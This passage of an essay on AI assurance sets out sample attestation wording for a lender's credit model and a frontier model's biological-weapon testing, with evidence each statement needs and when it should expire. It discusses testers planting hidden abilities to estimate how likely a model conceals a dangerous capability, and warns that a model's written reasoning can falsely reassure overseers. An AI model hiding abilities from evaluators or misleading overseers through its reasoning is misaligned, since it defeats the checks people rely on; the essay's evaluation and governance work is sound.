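| Process | "Validators who did not build the model completed our validation procedure on version 3.2 by February 10. They did not test the fraud filter that screens applications first." | The written procedure, dated records of each step, a complete list of the lender's models, and proof of which version the validators tested |
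| Accuracy | "The attached report gives the correct results for version 3.2 on all 50,000 applications from 2024. We do not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid." | The original results, a count of applications received and scored, and a rerun by someone outside the team |
| Conclusion | "I judge that using version 3.2 for personal loans of up to $10,000 will keep defaults and wrongful refusals within the limits our board set in January. This judgment expires on December 31, or earlier if the model changes or unemployment passes 6%." | The board's written limits, a comparison of approval rates, an estimate of how many refused applicants would have repaid, tests on data from a recession, and monitoring that would detect a change |

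The lender's existing records could support the process and accuracy statements. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that few resources for evaluating AI cover both how people build and use a system and what results it produces. Supporting the conclusion requires evidence of both, as well as how many of the people the lender refused would have repaid, which the lender doesn't know.

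To find out how many refused applicants would have repaid, the lender could approve 200 chosen at random from those the model would refuse. If 150 repaid, it could estimate the share at about 75%, give or take six percentage points. The 50 who didn't repay might cost it up to $500,000. If that is too much, the executive can leave the words "and wrongful refusals" out of the conclusion, and readers will see that the attestation covers the lender's losses but not its treatment of applicants.

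### The same exercise for a frontier model

The March test in the developer example checked whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Suppose the developer has now tested the May version properly, and its chief technology officer has to replace the sentence "The model poses no unreasonable risk of helping anyone make a biological weapon."

| Form | Wording | Evidence the signer needs |
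|---|---|---|
| Process | "Our biology team and an outside evaluator tested the exact version we are releasing, as our framework requires. Nobody tested its safeguards in Hindi." | Matching digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions, dated test records, and the evaluator's own statement about its access |
| Accuracy | "The report includes every biological test of this version. Our testers did not get workable instructions for a weapon. In an exercise with practice models, they found 17 of 20 hidden abilities." | A complete log of tests, an auditor's rerun of some of them, and the records of the exercise |
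| Conclusion | "I judge the chance that our testers missed this ability to be below 15%, the most our framework allows with the present safeguards. I cannot say how the model would behave in situations unlike our tests. This judgment expires if we train the model further." | An estimate made before testing, a limit set in advance, and evidence that the safeguards and security would hold if the model did have the ability |

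The 15% figure comes from the same reasoning as the earlier discussion of hidden abilities. Suppose experts thought before the tests that there was a 30% chance the model had the ability. The testers found 17 of 20 planted abilities, which suggests a success rate of 85%. If they find nothing in the model, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 6%. But with only 20 planted abilities, the testers' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%, which puts the remaining chance between about 1% and 14%. It could be higher still if the planted abilities were easier to find than real ones.

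Many people would be alarmed to learn that a company had released a model with up to a 15% chance of having such an ability. If the company had instead described the same evidence as showing that "the risk is low," outsiders would not have known what to object to. When the company gives numbers, they can ask where the 30% came from, why the limit is 15% and how much the company is relying on its safeguards.

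The 30% is a judgment, so the number can seem more precise than it is. If the experts' estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, the signer should report the range or decline to give a probability. Declining would be equivalent to an auditor's disclaimer, and it is the right choice for the model's behavior in situations unlike the tests, where the signer has no sound basis for any figure.

### When the statement should expire

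The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has consulted on how banks and other financial firms should adopt AI. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation* proposes that firms write a separate conclusion for each important use of AI. Each conclusion would identify the system and the limits on its operation, the evidence, the faults found, the remaining risks, the person who made the decision and the changes that would require a new assessment.

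The company insures AI systems and has its own standard, AIUC-1, which it cites in the response. It could gain customers if regulators asked for more documented assurance, and two of its staff contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The proposal is still sensible, and it doesn't require firms to use any particular standard. For the bank with a customer-service chatbot, it would mean assessing the chatbot as the bank has set it up, including which customer records it can read and whether it can move money. A developer's tests of the underlying model can't cover the bank's setup.

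The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also recommends keeping records of what a system did, such as the tools it used and the approvals it received, instead of relying on the system's written reasoning. That reasoning could falsely reassure a signer who treats it as an explanation.

An expiry condition would have helped the lender in the earlier example. If the executive had signed in February with the wording in the table, the conclusion would have expired on March 3, when the vendor replaced version 3.2 with version 3.3. But an expired statement protects applicants only if someone notices the expiry and acts on it, so the vendor has to announce updates and the lender has to decide beforehand how to respond. The lender might go back to version 3.2 or send refusals to a human reviewer until the new tests are complete.

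The harder problem is deciding which changes count. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company lists many, including new instructions to the model, new tools, a different group of customers and a newly discovered ability. It suggests repeating only the tests that a change affects, if the firm can show that the other results still hold. That works well for a credit model with a fixed list of inputs, but a small amount of extra training might affect almost anything a large language model does. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how big a change should require a new certification. Some chatbots would hardly ever have a valid attestation if every update counted, but a firm allowed to decide for itself may conclude that very few do.

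### Does narrow wording only protect the signer?

One objection is that a careful lawyer could narrow any statement until it was true but useless. California's privacy filing, with its counts and categories, is already close to that.

The objection is a good one if signers choose their own limits. A developer whose model did badly in Hindi could truthfully attest only to its English tests. Rule-makers can prevent this by setting the questions themselves. A form might ask which versions the company tested, in which languages, what it found, what it left out and why. The signer could answer "we don't know" but couldn't delete the question. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly asks evaluators to specify which risks they tested for and the contexts to which their results apply.

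Exceptions also have to carry consequences, though much milder ones than hiding a gap would. The SEC generally won't accept a public company's accounts with a qualified opinion, so the company has a strong reason to fix the problem before it files. An AI regulator could allow a release with untested languages on condition that the developer blocks them or tests them within 60 days.

The public may not learn about an attestation's limits, even if they are well chosen. Brundage and colleagues point out that people have long believed a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less. News reports may similarly shorten a carefully limited attestation to "company certifies AI as safe." A short public summary, with the exceptions in the same size of type as the findings, would help somewhat.

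A broad attestation that a model is safe is not obviously more informative, either. An executive who cannot know whether the model is safe adds no evidence by signing. The signature may make it easier to punish the executive after a disaster, which has some value, but it can also lead customers and regulators to stop asking questions beforehand.

Narrow wording leaves out who decided to go ahead despite the gaps, which the public is entitled to know. A rule could require the signer to add, "I approved this release knowing that these questions were open, for the following reasons." An executive can truthfully sign that without understanding how the model works internally, because it describes their own decision. It would also give them very little protection if the reasons were bad.
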